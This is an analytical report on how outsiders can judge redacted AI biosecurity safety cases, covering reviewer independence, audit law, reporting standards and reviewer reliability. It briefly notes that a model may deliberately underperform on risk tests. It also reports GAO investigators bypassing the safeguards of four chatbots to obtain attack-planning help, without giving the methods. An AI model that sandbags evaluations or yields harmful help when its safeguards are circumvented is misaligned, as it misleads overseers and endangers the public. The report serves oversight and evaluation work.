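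Reviewers may not disclose confidential information, but they can otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of the company's conduct. METR (2026) read the unredacted sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and covered the redactions in its review. However, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) did not judge whether Anthropic was right to keep supporting evidence private, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication.

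### When a review is compulsory

A "significantly redacted" report needs an outside review only if it also covers a model past Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. Heavy cuts to a section on biological weapons are therefore not enough by themselves to require one.

In November 2026, however, Anthropic said that it had reached the research threshold. Its next risk report is due by mid-February 2027. If version 3.4 of the policy still applies, and the report is significantly redacted and covers a model past the threshold, outsiders will have to review the whole report, including the sections on weapons. But Anthropic based its statement on expectations for future models, so it could argue that no model in the report has crossed the threshold. Whether a biologist outside the company has to see the biological argument would then depend on a capability unrelated to biology.

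The Long-Term Benefit Trust can close this gap. Since April 2026 it has been able to request a review of a whole report or of particular sections, so it could request a review of the weapons sections alone. It may choose a private review, which would inform the trust but not the public. Both thezvi and The Next Web noted that the trust had not requested any review of the August 2026 report.

Anthropic also promises to hire a third party about once a year to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. That check does not cover the quality of the arguments. But the third party could compare the public report with the full one to test whether Anthropic kept its promise to disclose every redaction.

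### A redaction reviewed by the developer's own model

One redaction in the August report got a critical review from an AI model. According to The Next Web, Anthropic gave an instance of Claude Mythos 5 access to its internal documents, Slack channels and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The model finished in 24 minutes. It first acknowledged the conflict of interest in having a Claude model assess a report on Claude models, then called the draft candid and largely faithful.

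The review also made three criticisms. One was that Anthropic had redacted an incident in full when it could have published an abstracted version. The model had rated this incident among the most informative about whether Anthropic's models behave as intended. Anthropic printed all three criticisms, called them fair, and said that with more time it would have been worthwhile to address the other two in more detail. Readers have the model's rating of the incident but no independent human account of it.

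The exercise has some value as a check on redactions. The model could search more internal material in half an hour than an outside expert could read in a month, and Anthropic published an answer that reflected badly on its own choices. But Anthropic trained the model, wrote its instructions and decided which files it could open, and a human reviewer in that position would fail the company's own test of independence.

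A model that can find a route around C that is missing from the bottleneck argument might also be able to reveal it to an attacker. If the developer relies on the model to confirm that the list of steps is complete, the developer has to explain why the same knowledge would not help someone carry out the attack. A model could more safely check whether the public and full versions agree, since this needs little knowledge of weapons.

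### Who could review the biology

METR has the most public experience reviewing Anthropic's reports, but it cannot do this review alone. It says it lacks the relevant expertise in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and it did not review the February report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons.

SecureBio is a more likely candidate. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *SecureBio AI*, report that the organisation's AI team tripled during 2025 and employs specialists in virology, machine learning, software and policy. It builds tests that go beyond a model's knowledge of biology to measure whether the model expands what people can do with it. It has also written a report on one of Anthropic's recent risk reports, and two of its staff helped write the STREAM standard.

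The same experience makes SecureBio less independent. Anthropic uses a virology test that SecureBio designed, and it consulted SecureBio about threats before introducing its stronger protections in 2025. If SecureBio reviewed the full case, it might have to judge its own test and a list of steps it had helped to shape. Anthropic's rules on financial interests and personal relationships do not clearly exclude this. The reviewer should state in the attestation which parts of the evidence they helped to produce, and someone else should review those parts.

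University scientists with no ties to AI companies could review the full case. Some know the relevant laboratory work better than any AI evaluator, but few know how a test can underestimate a model, for instance when the testers give it too little time or poor tools. A small panel could combine both kinds of knowledge if its members discuss the case together instead of each reading a separate part.

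Such scientists have reasons to refuse. Once they have read the list, anything they write in public about the same subject may look like a hint. If a biologist who had often said that C was hard fell silent after the review, attentive readers would infer something from that too. The developer should choose reviewers who rarely comment on the attack, or ask those who do to continue as before. It also has to pay reviewers enough to make up for a lasting restriction on their own work, and the fee must not depend on their verdict.

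### What an audit law would have to provide

Under Anthropic's rules, the company still decides in most cases whether a review takes place. A law could take that choice away from developers. States have begun to draft bills on AI audits, including Illinois's SB 315 and California's AB 1405. As introduced in 2025, the California bill would have auditors enrol with a state agency and would let people report misconduct by auditors. A public register would help readers judge whether to trust an auditor, but enrolment alone would not give anyone the right to read a developer's files.

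The most important provision for reviewing a bottleneck argument is the auditor's right to see evidence that the developer may lawfully withhold from the public. Without it, an auditor could confirm that the developer followed its published procedures but never learn whether the list of attack steps makes sense. Auditors will need the same right at the six companies that promised, under the September accord with the White House, to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026. An auditor whose contract covers only internal controls might check that a threat model exists without reading it.

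A law that gives auditors this access also has to protect what they learn. If they must file their working papers with a state agency, a public records request could expose the steps unless the law exempts those papers. Auditors would need secure storage and a legal duty of secrecy. The law should still require them to publish a verdict, because total secrecy would leave the public as uninformed as it is after a classified review.

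### Reading rooms for chemical-plant accidents

The United States has tried letting the public read but not copy sensitive documents. Under the Clean Air Act, about 15,000 plants that handled dangerous chemicals had to send the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) plans for preventing accidents. These included estimates of how far the effects of a worst-case release would reach and how many people lived within that distance. The EPA intended to put the full plans online so that residents could learn about the danger and press companies to reduce it. The FBI and the chemical industry objected that terrorists could search them for the plant where an attack would do the most harm.

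Congress responded in August 1999 with the Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act. The law exempted the accident analyses from freedom of information requests and required the government to weigh the benefits of publishing them against the risks. In 2000 the Justice Department concluded that posting the analyses online would increase the risk of an attack. That August, the EPA and the Justice Department issued a rule that created at least 50 reading rooms across the country.

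Anyone could visit after showing photo identification and signing a register. Each month, visitors could read the analyses for up to ten plants anywhere in the country, as well as for every plant in the area where they lived or worked. They could take notes but not make photocopies. Officials who needed the analyses for their work could have copies, but faced fines if they knowingly released them.

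The limits protected the collection as a whole more than they protected any single document. At ten plants a month, one person would need 125 years to read the analyses for all 15,000, although 100 people working together could do it in 15 months. The limits had very little effect on a resident worried about a nearby plant, but they created a great deal of work for anyone searching the country for the worst target.

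The EPA changed what it put online several times, but people who wanted the full analyses still had to visit a reading room. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the agency removed even the less sensitive parts of the plans from its website. Campaigners obtained much of that material through freedom of information requests and posted it online, without the restricted analyses. In 2024 the EPA introduced an online tool with general information from the plans, then took it down in April 2025.

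This arrangement would not work for a list of bottlenecks. The chemical analyses were safer one at a time because the main danger came from comparing thousands of them, but a list of five steps already contains the comparison an attacker needs. A ban on copying would not help either, because a visitor could memorize the list. A reading room is still useful for reviewers who have agreed to secrecy, because it keeps them from taking home the test questions and transcripts, which are too long to memorize.

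Another part of the 2000 rule comes closer to what the public needs from an attestation. The EPA set up a service that told people whether an accident at a plant might affect an address they submitted, without giving them the analysis behind the answer. Residents had to trust the EPA's records, as readers of an attestation have to trust the reviewer, but they got an answer to the question that concerned them most.

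## Judging a redacted bottleneck argument from outside

Most people who rely on a safety case, such as journalists, legislators and scientists in other fields, will read only its public version, perhaps with an attestation from someone who has read the rest. They can check much of the argument, but the errors that could most weaken it are usually in the part they cannot see.

### What the public version lets a reader check

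In the invented example, the developer claims that the "broad" model multiplies an untrained attacker's chance of success by at most 8. Its public evidence is a test in which 120 untrained people attempted a harmless task for each of the five steps. A reader can first check whether a test of that size could support that limit.

Suppose nobody completed one of the tasks. If the true success rate were 2.5%, a group of 120 would still produce no successes about one time in twenty, so the test can't rule out a rate that high. The developer argues that the whole attack can't succeed more often than any one step, so the lowest ceiling it could have found for the whole attack is 2.5%. With that ceiling, the multiplier can be capped at 8 only if the attack already succeeds at least 0.3% of the time with ordinary tools. A reader with good reason to think that only one novice in a thousand would succeed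 with ordinary tools can tell that something is wrong, because a test of 120 people could then support no limit on the multiplier below about 25.

The reader should also check how much time the comparison group had. The comparison exaggerates the uplift if the people using ordinary tools had less time than the people using the model, and understates it if they had more. The report should state which version of the model the testers used, whether its safeguards were off, and how long they spent on elicitation.

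A reader also needs to know what result would have changed the conclusion. In an invented example from McCaslin and colleagues, a developer registers a threshold with an outside party before testing a model on laboratory troubleshooting. A score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert skill. A higher score would be only weak evidence that the model has it, and would lead to more tests. If the developer had chosen the 60% threshold after seeing a score of 58%, that score would be much weaker evidence.

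Even a well-supported limit may be hard to interpret, because companies rarely state how much risk they accept. Stelling and colleagues examined 12 safety frameworks and scored all of them below 25% for defining a risk tolerance. A reader may therefore know that the multiplier is at most 8 but not whether the company would have held back a model with a multiplier of 20.

### Errors the redactions can hide

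None of these checks would reveal a missing step, a route around the bottleneck, a badly chosen proxy task or a wrong actor profile. A reader needs the names of the steps and some knowledge of the attack to find these problems.

Taken at face value, the developer's result at Step C would support a limit of 4 on total uplift. The published limit is 8, to allow for chance. The table shows what the same tests would support if the hidden part of the case contained one of three errors.

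| Hidden error (invented) | Limit the tests would support |
|---|---|
| None | 8 |
| A route around C that works 2% of the time with ordinary tools and 30% with the model | 21 |
| A proxy for C that does not measure what makes C hard | About 40 |
| A missing step that stops nine in ten attackers who use ordinary tools | 79 |

If the proxy for C is worthless, the next lowest success rate with the model is 50%, at Step E, which is about 40 times the 1.26% success rate with ordinary tools. If the developer missed a step, the attack is harder than they thought, and the success rate with ordinary tools falls from 1.26% to 0.126%. The success rate of the whole attack with the model is still at most 10%, but the model could be responsible for much more of it.

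Allowing for chance variation doubled the limit, while the hidden errors multiply it by about 3 to 10. Testing more people would reduce only the allowance for chance. With 1,200 participants, the developer could publish a lower limit even though its list would still omit the route around C.

A wrong actor profile has a different effect. The trained attacker in the example already succeeds 15.1% of the time with ordinary tools, so no model could raise that rate eightfold. The published limit would hold, but this attacker would still be far more likely to succeed than the untrained one. A reader can check whether the participants fitted the stated profile, but not whether the people planning attacks fit it.

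A bottleneck argument depends more on each hidden judgement than other safety claims do. If 10 of the 200 questions in a general biology test are badly written, the score is wrong by at most five percentage points. In a bottleneck argument, one bad task can undermine most of the evidence for protection if it tests a step the argument relies on heavily.

### Three model reports and the STREAM criteria

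Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, examined how much of the checkable information developers publish. They compared the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the STREAM standard, which the three researchers had helped write. They chose these reports for being among the most detailed available, so the results probably make the industry look more transparent than it is.

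The standard's 28 criteria cover how a test relates to a threat, how the developer built and graded it, elicitation, the model's results, the baseline, and the interpretation. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders, so normally no more than 23 apply to one test. For most tests, two of the three researchers separately judged each criterion as met, partly met or not met, and wrote down their reasons. Only one made the initial assessment of the Gemini report. All three then settled disagreements, occasionally by vote, and invited the companies to object before they finished.

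Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met for some test in at least one report, and 8 of those were fully met. No report met the other 7. Scores for individual tests were much lower than this combined score. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for a test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for its long-form questions on biological risk. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19.

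Reed and colleagues single out three things missing from every report: example questions, full details of elicitation, and the results that would have overturned the conclusion. They also show how an omission can mislead. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see a modest improvement but not how the model compared with human experts, which matters most for a claim that a model lacks expert ability. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, the model was ahead on three of the six tests and might have been level on the other three. One of the human scores came from a harder version of the test, so that comparison is rough.

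Reviewers can disagree even about whether a report includes a baseline. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI developers, lists human and expert baselines for the Gemini 2.5 Pro report in its table of company disclosures, but Reed and colleagues found none for the chemical and biological benchmarks. The table lists no chemical or biological tests for the models from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba.

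The problem in the o3 report was the format of a test. OpenAI asked the model to pick one correct answer to each question about problems in virology experiments, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. The test's designers later published a harder method that requires a model to find every correct answer. Under that method, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI could not have used the harder method before it was published, but a reader of its report would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at this task.

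Anthropic reported testing Claude Opus 4 on a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons. Reed and colleagues point out that readers could not tell whether the questions were about facts or planning. Readers could still calculate the statistical margin. A score of 50% on 33 questions is uncertain by about 17 percentage points in each direction, even if all the questions are good.

The comparison is old, and it excluded trials with human participants, which are central to the invented bottleneck argument. Reed and colleagues recommended repeating it for newer models, but nobody appears to have published a repeat. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives more recent grades. It ranked Anthropic first overall and OpenAI first for risk assessment, because OpenAI had a broader set of tests and more varied outside testing. These grades cover a company's general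 practice, so a reader cannot use them to decide whether a particular limit is right.

*Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes combining a developer's documentation with data from the test runs and background on each benchmark, in a form suited to each kind of reader. No earlier scheme, including STREAM, combined all of these. A reader could then see immediately that two developers had used different versions of the same test.

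### Omissions that a hazard could excuse

A developer may leave something out because it is dangerous or commercially valuable, or because nobody thought to include it. Readers often cannot tell which, but they can ask whether a hazard could plausibly explain the omission.

Three items are missing from every report, and information hazards are at most part of the reason for two of them. A developer can replace a dangerous example question with a harmless one, and can describe its elicitation without giving the exact prompts. Reed and colleagues suggest an attestation for any elicitation details that a developer withholds.

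Information hazard is a poor reason for the third omission, leaving out what result would have changed the conclusion, because a threshold for the whole attack does not identify any step. The developer could write that it would have withdrawn its claim if the tests had failed to rule out a multiplier above 8. No attacker could use that sentence, and without it readers do not know whether any result would have counted against the model.

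Several other STREAM criteria ask for information that is equally harmless to publish. Developers can report how often the graders agreed, how many times they ran each test, and what they expect from the next model. They can also state how many days their staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether anyone seriously disagreed with the conclusion. A general notice about public safety doesn't explain why a report would omit all of these.

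SecureBio does not let developers redact its results to conceal a model's performance or an unfavourable finding. If SecureBio removes something itself, it states whether the removal materially affects its conclusions. Readers of a bottleneck argument have reason to be suspicious of a report in which every published detail supports the developer.

### The GAO's covert tests

In November 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) released redacted results from covert tests of AI systems. GAO audits the government for Congress, and the halt on publications by the government's AI testing centre did not stop it from publishing. Its report claims that AI systems provided dangerous help, which is not a bottleneck argument, but outside readers face many of the same questions in judging it.

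According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, investigators tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026 using two invented scenarios. One was an attack meant to kill many people, and the other was an attack on infrastructure meant to cause economic damage. The investigators randomly assigned two systems to each scenario (MeriTalk, 2026). All four systems refused some requests or otherwise resisted, but the investigators got around the safeguards every time. They took under 12 hours per system to get information they considered usable for an attack. GAO checked this information through research, site visits and interviews with experts.

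GAO did not publish the prompts, the methods for bypassing safeguards, or which system produced which results. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) says GAO withheld them out of concern that others could repeat the tests. That concern explains the missing prompts well. It also gives some support to withholding the names, since someone planning an attack could otherwise choose the system that had been most useful. But without the names, members of the public cannot find out how badly a system they use performed.

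OpenAI objected that GAO did not consistently separate ChatGPT's contributions from those of the investigators, outside research and GAO's own analysis. The investigators had indeed assembled the plans from the systems' answers, other sources and their own experience. GAO referred OpenAI to its description of the method and replied that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information someone could use in an attack.

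Both statements can be true. Suppose the investigators knew how to do C, the hardest step in the invented five-step attack, and the AI system supplied everything else. Even perfect help at the other four steps would multiply an untrained attacker's chance of success by no more than 4. If the system had also supplied C, the multiplier could be as high as 79. The finished plan would look the same in both cases, so a reader can't judge how much the system helped without knowing who supplied C.

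An independent expert with access to the transcripts could settle this by picking out the ten details that an untrained person would have found hardest to obtain and reporting how many came from the AI system. GAO could publish that number for each test and keep the details secret.

Anthropic separately objected that GAO had no comparison without an AI model and therefore no measure of uplift, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but told the company that measuring any gain in speed was outside its scope. GAO nevertheless states in its summary that the systems produced viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months". GAO acknowledges that the information "wasn't new", so the time saved is most of what the systems could have added, and an outsider can see from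 the public record that GAO did not measure it.

The small number of tests weakens only some of GAO's conclusions. GAO needed only one success on each system to show that skilled investigators could get round the safeguards, but it cannot estimate from these tests how often such attempts work. Even if each attempt had only an even chance of success, four out of four would succeed about one time in sixteen. GAO accepted that it had run too few trials for statistical significance and that the results do not support a ranking of the four systems.

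The companies had reasons to dispute the findings, so their replies are useful evidence. In AP's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026), Anthropic accepts that a determined tester can get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request, although it could not verify GAO's results. OpenAI identified three responses that fell short of its policies. An outsider who hasn't seen the prompts can therefore be fairly confident that the safeguards failed in some cases.

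OpenAI's defence of its newer model is harder to assess. The company replayed the requests behind 325 responses on GPT-6 Astra, which it said generally refused more often or gave safer answers. The published report contains no independent check of this. The replay also used wording that the investigators had adapted to an older model, whereas a real attacker whose request failed would reword it. If the three poor responses were among the 325, they made up less than 1%, but an attacker stuck at one step would need only one of them to be about that step.

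It is also unclear whether the plans would have worked. GAO called them "largely viable", but it left some instructions untested and changed some of its checks for safety reasons. It also found errors, including inaccurate maps. GAO did not see the full chat histories because two of the companies removed parts of them, and it could not determine whether the removals were safety measures or mistakes.

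### Secrecy and weak evidence

The most common complaint about secret evidence is that it protects companies. McCaslin and colleagues note that Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests, and that Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market. An AI developer with a weak inability argument could similarly describe its weakest evidence as too dangerous to publish. It might believe this, since nobody outside the company could point out the weakness.

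Secrecy can also protect exaggerated claims of danger. A government or a non-profit could announce an alarming result and withhold the baseline that would make it look ordinary. Milton Leitenberg had already complained of exaggeration in American bioterrorism policy. Anthropic's complaint about GAO concerns the same possibility, though the company has an obvious interest in making it.

The newsletter *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* (2026) summarises biosecurity specialists' reply, as given by one of them. The specialist accepts that tests of biological risk have serious faults. Testers may not draw out a model's best performance, a model may deliberately do badly, and the test may not measure the ability that matters. But the specialist argues that missing a real danger would do far more harm than raising a false alarm, and that critics who want to wait for better evidence rarely consider the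 harm that waiting could do.

The arithmetic supports this up to a point. Suppose restricting a harmless model does one unit of harm, and releasing a dangerous one without restrictions does 50. Restrictions are then worthwhile whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds about 2%, so evidence far too weak to publish as a scientific finding could justify them.

This is a good argument for precautions, but not for hiding how weak the evidence is. If a 2% chance is enough to act on, officials and companies lose little by admitting that the chance is only 2%. If they never admit it, nobody can tell when better evidence should end the restrictions. The argument also makes an inability claim harder to support, because the developer would have to show that the chance of danger is below 2%, largely with evidence the public cannot read.

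### How much a reviewer's approval should count

When outsiders can't examine the evidence behind a redacted argument, their confidence in it depends mostly on how well a reviewer can tell sound arguments from unsound ones.

A reader initially gives a 60% chance that a developer's bottleneck argument is sound. The developer then publishes a redacted report. Such a report would appear 95% of the time if the argument were sound, and still 70% of the time if it were unsound, because the developer's staff would catch some flaws before publication but miss most of them.

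Out of 100 such arguments, 60 would be sound and 40 unsound. Reports would appear for 57 of the sound ones and 28 of the unsound ones, so a published argument would have a 57 in 85 chance, or 67%, of being sound. Reading the report raises the reader's confidence by only seven percentage points, because a developer with an unsound argument would usually have published a similar report.

Now an outside reviewer reads the full version. Strict and lenient reviewers both approve 90% of sound cases, but a strict reviewer approves 20% of unsound ones and a lenient reviewer approves 70%.

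| What the reader has learned | Chance that the case is sound |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 60% |
| The developer published a redacted report | 67% |
| A strict reviewer approved the full case | 90% |
| A lenient reviewer approved it | 72% |
| A strict reviewer objected | 20% |
| A lenient reviewer objected | 40% |

Of the 85 published cases, the strict reviewer would approve about 51 sound and 6 unsound ones, and the lenient reviewer about 51 sound and 20 unsound ones. Approvals from six lenient reviewers working independently would raise the reader's confidence as much as one approval from the strict reviewer. Six approvals would not be enough if the lenient reviewers had similar training and overlooked the same routes.

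The difference can change whether a model should be restricted. Suppose one in ten unsound cases conceals a model that would help an attacker. The chance that an approved case conceals such a model is then about 1% if the strict reviewer approved it and 2.8% if the lenient reviewer did. Restrictions become worthwhile at 2%, so a model whose case the lenient reviewer approved should still have them.

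A careful reviewer and a lenient one could both publish the word "approved", so readers need some way to tell them apart. A reviewer's past decisions are one clue, because somebody who has approved every case may be lenient. A more direct test would give the reviewer 20 safety cases about invented attacks, some with deliberate flaws such as a missing step or an unsuitable proxy. Because no real attack would be involved, the organisers could publish how many of the flaws the reviewer found. The exercise would not test the reviewer's knowledge of real biology, so readers would still need to know the reviewer's qualifications.

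An approval is also evidence only about what the reviewer examined. A reviewer who checked the statistics but never looked for missing steps would approve an incomplete case as readily as a complete one, so the approval should not change the reader's confidence that no steps are missing.

### A checklist for readers

1. Could a test with this many people or questions support the published limit?
2. Does the report give the model version, the state of the safeguards, the elicitation effort and the uncertainty in the results?
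3. Who was in the comparison group, and did they have the same time and tools?
4. What result would have changed the conclusion, and did the developer decide this before testing?
5. For each omission, could publishing the item really help an attacker?
6. Did someone independent search for missing steps and other routes, and judge the proxies and the actor profile?
7. How often does that reviewer object, and is there any record of the flaws the reviewer has missed?
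8. If the argument turned out to be wrong, what would still prevent harm?
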